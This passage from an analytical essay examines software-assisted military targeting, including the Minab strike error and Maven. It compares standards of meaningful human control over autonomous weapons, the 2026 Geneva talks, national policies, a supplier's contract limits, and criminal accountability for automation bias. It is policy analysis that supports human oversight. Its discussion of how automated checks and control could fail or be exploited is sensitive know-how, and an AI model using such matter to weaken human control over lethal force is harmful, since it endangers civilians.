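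Without Maven, staff working by hand from the same database could easily have made the same mistake, especially with the site so close to a real naval base. They might also have prepared fewer targets and left this one for later, or spent longer on it. No public evidence shows which is more likely. The software's clearest contribution is that it let a small and shrinking workforce approve a very long list of targets.

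### A correction that did not travel

Some people argue that software is easy to correct because one repair reaches every copy. In a sense, the Minab case supports this argument. The site had an entry in a central database, and an authorised person could presumably have changed "naval facility" to "school" in a few minutes. Every planner who opened the file afterwards would have seen the new label, and Maven would have read it too.

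The analyst who spotted the error in 2019 had no such route. The observation stayed in a separate tool for at least six years, while everyone who used the database continued to receive the old classification. Correctability therefore depends on whether someone who notices an error can reach the person who controls the record, and whether that person acts, as well as on how easily engineers can alter a program.

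Because the analyst had written the observation down, investigators could later find it and work out where it had stopped being passed on. If the analyst had only mentioned it to a colleague, the inquiry might have concluded that nobody knew. Supporters of software say it makes this kind of inspection easier, but here the benefit came after more than 150 people had died.

Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that more automation is the answer. Software could compare each target with public sources such as Google Maps and send anything odd to a person. It would probably have flagged a school with its own website. Since buildings don't move, staff can usually set a doubtful one aside for a day, although planners of a surprise attack may not want to. An enemy who knew about the check could label a depot as a school to exploit it, so a person would still have to look at each flagged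 case.

Palantir has since given Maven functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and look for reasons to disqualify the target, according to Bloomberg. These could be valuable, particularly if they draw on sources outside the target database, but they could also make staff more confident that the software has done the checking. The Pentagon could test them by planting outdated entries in an exercise and counting how many the software flags and how many of the rest staff find themselves.

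## What meaningful human control requires

Several people approved the attack on Minab without catching the mistake. A standard of human control is useful only if it distinguishes approvals like these from reviews that would have caught it.

The proposed standards are easier to compare on one case. Suppose that software suggests the headquarters in Tripoli as a target, based on phone records and intercepts. At four in the afternoon an officer approves a drone attack on it for two the next morning. Jamming will cut the drone's radio link for the last ten minutes of its flight. At nine that evening three families take shelter on the ground floor, and nobody tells the officer.

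### Information, a deliberate act and someone to answer

The British campaign group Article 36 put the phrase "meaningful human control" at the centre of the debate in 2013. Amoroso and Tamburrini write in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?* that the group wanted the law to require such control over every individual attack. The group set three conditions. The people planning an attack must have adequate information about the target area, the weapon's effects and why the object was suggested as a target. A person must take a positive step to start the attack. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result.

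In Tripoli, a bare risk score would not meet the demand for information, because it gives the officer no reasons to weigh. If he also read the intercepts and saw a picture of the empty ground floor, he would know enough when he approved the attack at four in the afternoon, but not when it took place at two. Under a strict reading of the formula, somebody would have to look again shortly before the attack, though under a lenient one the afternoon's approval would be enough.

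Critics therefore call the formula vague. Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that its ambiguity is constructive, since governments that disagree about the details can at least discuss the same question. It also lets them avoid the harder task of defining where automation ends and autonomy begins. This is a good defence of the phrase as a way to start negotiations, but the phrase doesn't help an officer in Tripoli decide whether to order a second look.

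### Sharkey's levels

The roboticist Noel Sharkey made the question more precise by ranking who does what. Amoroso and Tamburrini use a slightly modified version of his scale:

| Level | Division of work | In Tripoli |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | Analysts find the headquarters and a pilot bombs it |
| 2 | Software suggests several targets and a person chooses | An officer picks the headquarters from a list of five buildings |
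| 3 | Software selects a target and a person must approve it | Software puts forward the headquarters and an officer says yes or no |
| 4 | Software selects and attacks, and a supervisor can stop it | The drone picks a building while a supervisor watches its video |
| 5 | Software selects and attacks with no further human involvement | The drone picks a building and nobody can stop it |

The Tripoli plan is at level 3 as long as the drone flies to the building the officer approved. If the drone could choose among several buildings, the plan would start at level 4 and fall to level 5 when the jamming began, because a supervisor can veto an attack only while the link works.

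The scale is limited because it records who acts but not how well. The Israeli officer who reportedly spent 20 seconds on each name was working at level 3, and an officer who spent an hour on each would be too. Sharkey recognized this and wanted people to deliberate about a target even at level 2. He rejected level 3 because he expected automation bias. The experiments with military personnel found less of that bias than he feared, though they did not test a long shift. The scale is still useful for exposing misleading claims quickly, since "a human is in the loop" can describe any of the first three levels.

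### Reasons and responsibility

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed in 2018 that control depends on two conditions, rather than on a person's position in the system. The first, which they call tracking, requires the whole system of people and machines to respond to the relevant human reasons for and against acting, and to the facts that bear on them. The second, tracing, requires at least one identifiable person in the chain of design and use to understand what the system can do and recognise their own moral responsibility for it.

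The families on the ground floor are a strong reason not to attack. A drone that flies to stored coordinates doesn't respond to their presence, so the Tripoli plan fails the tracking condition even though an officer approved it. A manned bomber would also fail if its pilot could not see the families or be told about them. A drone that could recognise people at the windows and turn back would do better on this condition, even with its radio jammed.

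Tracing requires that the officer understand the system. Some of the staff who prepared the Iran strikes reportedly expected Maven to warn them about outdated intelligence. An officer who believed this would not meet the requirement, however senior he was.

It is hard to verify that a machine responds to reasons, because testers can try only the situations they think of. A drone might turn back from people at a window but attack when the same people are asleep in a back room. The philosophers' account also leaves open whose reasons count, since a commander, a lawyer and a resident of Tripoli would list different ones. A force can still test for particular reasons that the law already recognises. In an exercise, it could stage the arrival of civilians after an attack has been approved, repeat this in different ways and count how often the attack goes ahead. This would expose a plan that responds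 to no relevant reasons, though it would not prove that the system responds to all of them.

The tracing condition has a different weakness. The only person who fully understands the drone may be an engineer who left the company years ago and never heard of the headquarters. He could explain the failure afterwards but could not have prevented it.

### Rules that differ by mission

Amoroso and Tamburrini think that no single level of human control suits both a rocket defence and an attack in a city. A uniform rule would either forbid Iron Dome or allow too much autonomy elsewhere. They want human control to prevent breaches of the law, make it possible to hold someone accountable, and leave decisions about people's lives to a moral agent. They derive "if-then" rules from these aims. The "if" part describes the mission, the place and the way the weapon works, and the "then" part sets the level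 of control.

- Levels 1 and 2 apply by default.
- Level 3 may be enough for a planned attack on a target that people have identified and mapped with reasonable certainty. It may also be enough for targets that turn up during a mission, if a person has confirmed that no civilians are in the area.
- Level 4 may be acceptable for weapons that defend occupied sites or vehicles, such as Phalanx and Iron Dome.
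- Loitering, swarming and learned decision-making make a weapon less predictable, so each is a reason to require more human control.
- Level 5 is never acceptable.

This is the most practical of the academic proposals, because a lawyer could apply it to a mission plan. It also gives states that own missile defences a reason to sign, since their weapons would be listed as exceptions. But every exception would need international agreement, and a state could argue about whether its drone "loiters".

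The rules also fail to address the Tripoli case, where civilians arrive after the decision to attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini relax the requirement for planned attacks because people made the decision beforehand. They demand confirmation that civilians are absent only for targets found during the mission. Yet they criticise a Dutch proposal to place human control at the planning stage, partly because it leaves the weapon unrestrained after launch in places where civilians live. By the same reasoning, their exception for planned attacks needs a condition on how recently somebody must have checked the building.

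### Certifying performance

Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, would drop the demand for control. In her Technology and Society article, she doubts that a person who releases a weapon from 4,000 miles away exercises meaningful control. A pilot near the target may also be too busy and frightened to exercise it. She thinks people exercise the most meaningful control when they decide beforehand which targets to attack and under what conditions.

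She distinguishes two layers. In the first, a senior decision-maker certifies that a target is legitimate. In the second, engineers show that the weapon can find and attack that target better than a person would in similar circumstances. A Tomahawk cruise missile meets the second requirement when it attacks a fixed, well-mapped building. Weapons that use machine learning to recognise moving targets did not meet it when she wrote in 2019, and she did not expect that to change soon. She argues that if they ever did, armies would have a duty to use them.

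Her own example shows where this can go wrong. In 1999 an American aircraft dropped a satellite-guided bomb on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists. The intended target was a Yugoslav supply warehouse about 500 yards away. The bomb hit the coordinates it was given, as the Tomahawk did at Minab. The CIA had supplied the wrong coordinates, partly because of faulty maps, and the review didn't catch the mistake.

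Cummings can answer that she wants strict certification at both layers, and that a mistake in choosing the target at least leaves a clear line of accountability. But she gives much more detail about testing weapons than about testing the people and databases that produce targets. In Tripoli her standard would establish that the drone can hit the right building, but it would help the families only if the target's certification expired when the facts changed.

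Proving that a weapon is better than a person would also take many trials. If a weapon makes no mistakes in 300 independent trials, its true error rate could still be about 1 percent. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 trials without a mistake. Those trials would have to resemble the next war, and Cummings admits that engineers don't know how to predict failures in unforeseen conditions. She would at least put the burden of proof on the companies and the armed forces, and end American weapons manufacturers' protection from liability.

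Her approach can be combined with human control. An army could certify an officer and a program together, based on the share of planted mistakes they catch.

### Commanders and handlers

Two proposals from 2026 start from relationships that are already familiar to armies. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue that control defeats the purpose of an autonomous machine, because an enemy can jam the supervisor's link and waiting for a person gives up speed. They prefer the model of mission command, in which a commander states the purpose, limits and acceptable risk, and subordinates decide how to carry out the task.

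They illustrate this with a robot vehicle that takes a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander tells it to favour concealment over speed and to report back if a detour would add more than 5 percent to the journey. A fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7 percent. The robot asks for permission, its message doesn't get through, and it takes the detour because it judges that this serves the commander's purpose. The commander approves afterwards.

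For an ambulance this seems sensible. An armed drone with the same freedom might detect 17 people in the Tripoli headquarters instead of the expected 12, lose its link and decide that the commander would want the attack anyway. Hepworth and colleagues do insist on limits, training and certification, and a commander could order the drone to return whenever it loses contact. That order would protect the families better than their story suggests, but it would give up some of the independence that Hepworth and colleagues want. They concede that mutual trust, one of the principles of mission command, doesn't apply to machines, and that machines can share a commander's understanding only in some respects.

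Wood compares the user of an opaque system to a dog handler and makes that one person responsible for knowing when to release it. He distinguishes several kinds of trust. A system may be capable and reliable at hitting vehicles but take no account of the civilians beside them. Another may deserve more trust of a different kind because its designers built in restraint, so it attacks less often. In Tripoli, a handler who had flown many missions with the drone would know that it can't see through a roof, and might refuse to release it over a building that people could enter after dark.

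An update can change a program overnight, though, and the handler's experience with the old version may then mislead her. Wood's proposal would require her to train with each new version, as pilots do with modified aircraft. He also hopes that people will eventually regard such systems as collaborators, but someone who sees a machine as loyal may stop checking it. Hepworth and colleagues imagine a platoon that treats its supply robot like a loyal dog, although the robot follows the sergeant only because of a quirk in its programming.

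### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Since 2012, the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 has required that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The 2023 version kept that phrase. The presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered the department to update that version.

The directive's duty concerns design. It doesn't require a person to approve each target, and it doesn't specify how much judgment is appropriate. An officer who chooses the Tripoli building, the hour and the weapon has probably exercised enough judgment, whether or not anyone checks again at midnight.

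American officials defend this flexibility. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* reports that the United States has consistently opposed fixed formulas such as "meaningful human control" in the UN talks. A ship under missile attack and a staff planning a raid need different amounts of human judgment, but Amoroso and Tamburrini show that a rule can vary with the situation and still specify what each one requires. The American phrase leaves that decision to the department that wants to use the weapon.

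### What the states agreed in Geneva

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 states have joined and which already restricts mines and blinding lasers. On the night of 4 September 2026, an expert group adopted a non-binding set of elements for a possible agreement. The group's chair told a later meeting, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, that the text requires control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the law of armed conflict. The text also describes how people exercise both, and covers risk reduction and accountability.

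Human Rights Watch welcomes these elements in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) but says that some states, including Russia and the United States, weakened the text. The final version no longer mentions design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. The Straits Times reports in *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* that the United States sought flexibility on human judgment in particular.

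Human Rights Watch's list of deletions includes no clause on human review of software-generated targets, but the deletions still matter for such a review. An officer needs an explanation to know why a building is on a target list, and an investigator needs a trace to know how it got there. The chair says the text still requires people to be able to understand a weapon's use and expected effects in different circumstances. That covers some of what "predictability" covered, but an officer could understand what a bomb will do to the headquarters without knowing why the software chose that building.

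Delegates even discussed the order of the words. They had been negotiating over "human judgement and control", but the new text has "control and human judgment", which could suggest that something other than a human might do the controlling. According to a United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the old wording but accepted the new one because it thought the text was clear that people exercise the control.

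A more important question was when people exercise control. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that the chair had asked states whether control could take place before a weapon selects its target. People who launch pilotless drones in Ukraine have control only before that point. Just before the text was adopted, Turkey stated for the record that the references to control and judgment create no new legal standard and don't require constant direct control in every phase. It also said that it did not regard the text as a step towards a treaty. If other states read the text the same way, the afternoon approval in Tripoli could count as enough control under it.

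In another United Nations transcript, the chair also explains the definition. It applies to a weapon based on what the weapon can do, whatever its designers intended. A weapon falls under the definition if people give it a category of targets and it determines which objects to attack. The definition treats a specific group of targets, such as a particular enemy formation, differently if the people planning the attack chose that group. A drone told to attack command vehicles anywhere in Tripoli would therefore count as autonomous. It is less clear how the definition treats a drone that could choose its own target but flies to one building that an officer picked.

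The review conference, which began on 16 November, agreed early on the 21st to two more years of work. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the expert group is to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The mandate says "develop" because some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Most states wanted a binding agreement, but the United States and Russia opposed one. A month earlier, in a committee of the UN General Assembly, 163 states had supported a call for negotiations. The convention works by consensus, though, so a large majority can't overrule a few objectors.

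The UN's disarmament chief called the outcome a significant achievement, while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Both descriptions fit, because states have agreed for the first time to draft something, but the Secretary-General had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026.

### Software that only advises

None of these rules was written mainly for the software used in the best-documented cases. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the UN talks concern autonomous weapons, whereas Lavender and Maven propose targets that an officer approves. Decision-support systems fall outside the Geneva definition as long as that approval counts as human intervention. The American directive also leaves them out.

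An earlier draft, from 2024, might have narrowed this gap by extending the definition to weapons that need only "nominal human input" after somebody activates them. Article 36's *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) supported this wording as a way to close loopholes. The wording could have covered a drone when an officer approves everything on its screen, but it would have covered Lavender only if states had treated the list, the officer and the bomber as one weapon system.

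The ICRC (2026) wants any treaty to go further than the September text by banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and restricting the others to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. An ordinary house that a command staff has taken over is a military objective because of its use, not its nature. Under this proposal, an autonomous drone could not select the Tripoli headquarters if the headquarters were in such a house. Software could still recommend the house to an officer as a target, and a piloted aircraft could still bomb it.

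The general law of war still applies to those attacks, including the duty to take precautions. At Minab, that duty would have been enough if the staff had met it. But it sets no minimum time, has no rule about the age of data and does not require the software's output to be kept. A separate agreement on decision support could add these rules, and would probably be easier to verify than a limit on what a drone's computer can recognise.

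### British policy and an American contract

Britain told the UN talks in 2018 that its weapons would always be under human control. Its 2022 policy on military AI, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, is more flexible. It calls for "context-appropriate human involvement", which can mean supervision in real time or limits that people set in advance. That would allow the Tripoli attack as planned. The 2025 Strategic Defence Review announced a "digital targeting web" for 2027 that is meant to connect sensors, decision-makers and weapons so that forces can strike faster. In September 2026 Britain supported further UN work that could win broad agreement, but did not call for a treaty in its statement. The targeting web may matter more than the policy on autonomous weapons, because it mostly speeds up decision support.

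In the United States, one supplier, Anthropic, tried to set limits by contract, refusing to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a February 2026 statement that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons, though he did not rule them out for the future. The Pentagon wanted permission for all lawful uses. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that it did not want to develop weapons that operate without human involvement, but that no company would dictate how it makes operational decisions. The supply chain designation followed in March.

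The two sides described similar intentions but disagreed about who should decide. The Pentagon has a fair point that elected governments, not companies, should make the rules for their armed forces. A supplier that can withdraw a tool during a war also has a power that voters never gave it. But a promise to use a model lawfully rules out little when the main American rule requires only "appropriate" judgment, which strengthens Anthropic's position. The company may also know more than its customer about how the model fails.

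For Tripoli, the dispute makes little difference. Claude reportedly ranked targets and drafted legal justifications in the war with Iran, and Anthropic's restriction on weapons doesn't forbid this use as long as a person approves the attack.

### Who answers for misplaced trust

Suppose the software wrongly identified the Tripoli building as a headquarters, the officer believed it, and the families died. The international lawyer Antonio Coco has examined how automation bias affects criminal responsibility in such cases. The difficulty is the mental element, meaning what the accused knew or intended.

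Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, intentionally attacking civilians is a war crime. A mistake about the facts excludes guilt if it means there was no such intention. An officer who sincerely believed that a building was a headquarters did not intend to attack civilians, even if he was careless. So automation bias, which makes a human check less useful, can also protect the person who should have made the check from conviction.

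The result may change if the officer had doubts. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted that recklessness, but not negligence, could be enough for this crime. An officer who knows that one name in ten is wrong, has time to look and approves every name unread might be reckless, but one who had been told that the software was thoroughly tested probably would not be. Prosecutors would need to show what the officer knew about the error rate, so armies have a practical reason to record what they tell their staff.

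Convicting his commander would not be easy either. Commanders can be guilty of failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes, but if the officer lacked the necessary intention, he may not have committed a crime. A prosecutor might instead accuse the commander of a crime of his own, for ordering staff to approve a list without checks. If 100 of the 1,000 names on the list are wrong, the commander can be almost certain that some civilians will die as targets, but he can say of any single name that the man was probably a fighter. No international court has settled whether giving the order with that knowledge amounts to intending to attack civilians.

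Amoroso and Tamburrini call the result an accountability gap. Commanders, programmers, manufacturers and the officials who reviewed the weapon can each point to their own limited role and to the system's complexity. Hepworth and colleagues reply that a chain of human decisions always leads to the use of a machine. They are right, and Wood is right that an army can name one of the people involved as the handler beforehand. But naming a responsible person doesn't prove that he had a guilty mind. Military discipline can punish negligence that falls short of a war crime, and a state can owe compensation even if no individual is guilty. The families' relatives would have a better chance with a compensation claim than with a prosecution, provided they could find out who attacked the house and why.

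### What an inspector could check

"Meaningful" and "appropriate" can't be read off a file, but some of the conditions for control leave traces in one. An inspector with access to a force's records could look for these:

| Condition | Observable test | Standard that demands it |
|---|---|---|
| Time per decision | Minutes spent on each target, logged over whole shifts | Common elements of human control listed by Hepworth and colleagues, which include time to understand the information |
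| Independent information | A dated source that the software did not use | None in so many words. Article 36 asks for adequate information, and Bode and Watts for the ability to question the output |
| Power to refuse | Share of planted errors that officers reject, and what happens to officers who refuse | Sharkey's levels 1 to 3, and the default rule of Amoroso and Tamburrini |
| A record that permits reconstruction | Inputs, software version, settings and approvals, all linked to the strike | Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition, in part. The Geneva text dropped the word "traceability" |
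| A route for corrections | Days between somebody's report of an error and the change in the database that planners use | None directly. Cummings's certification of targets comes closest |
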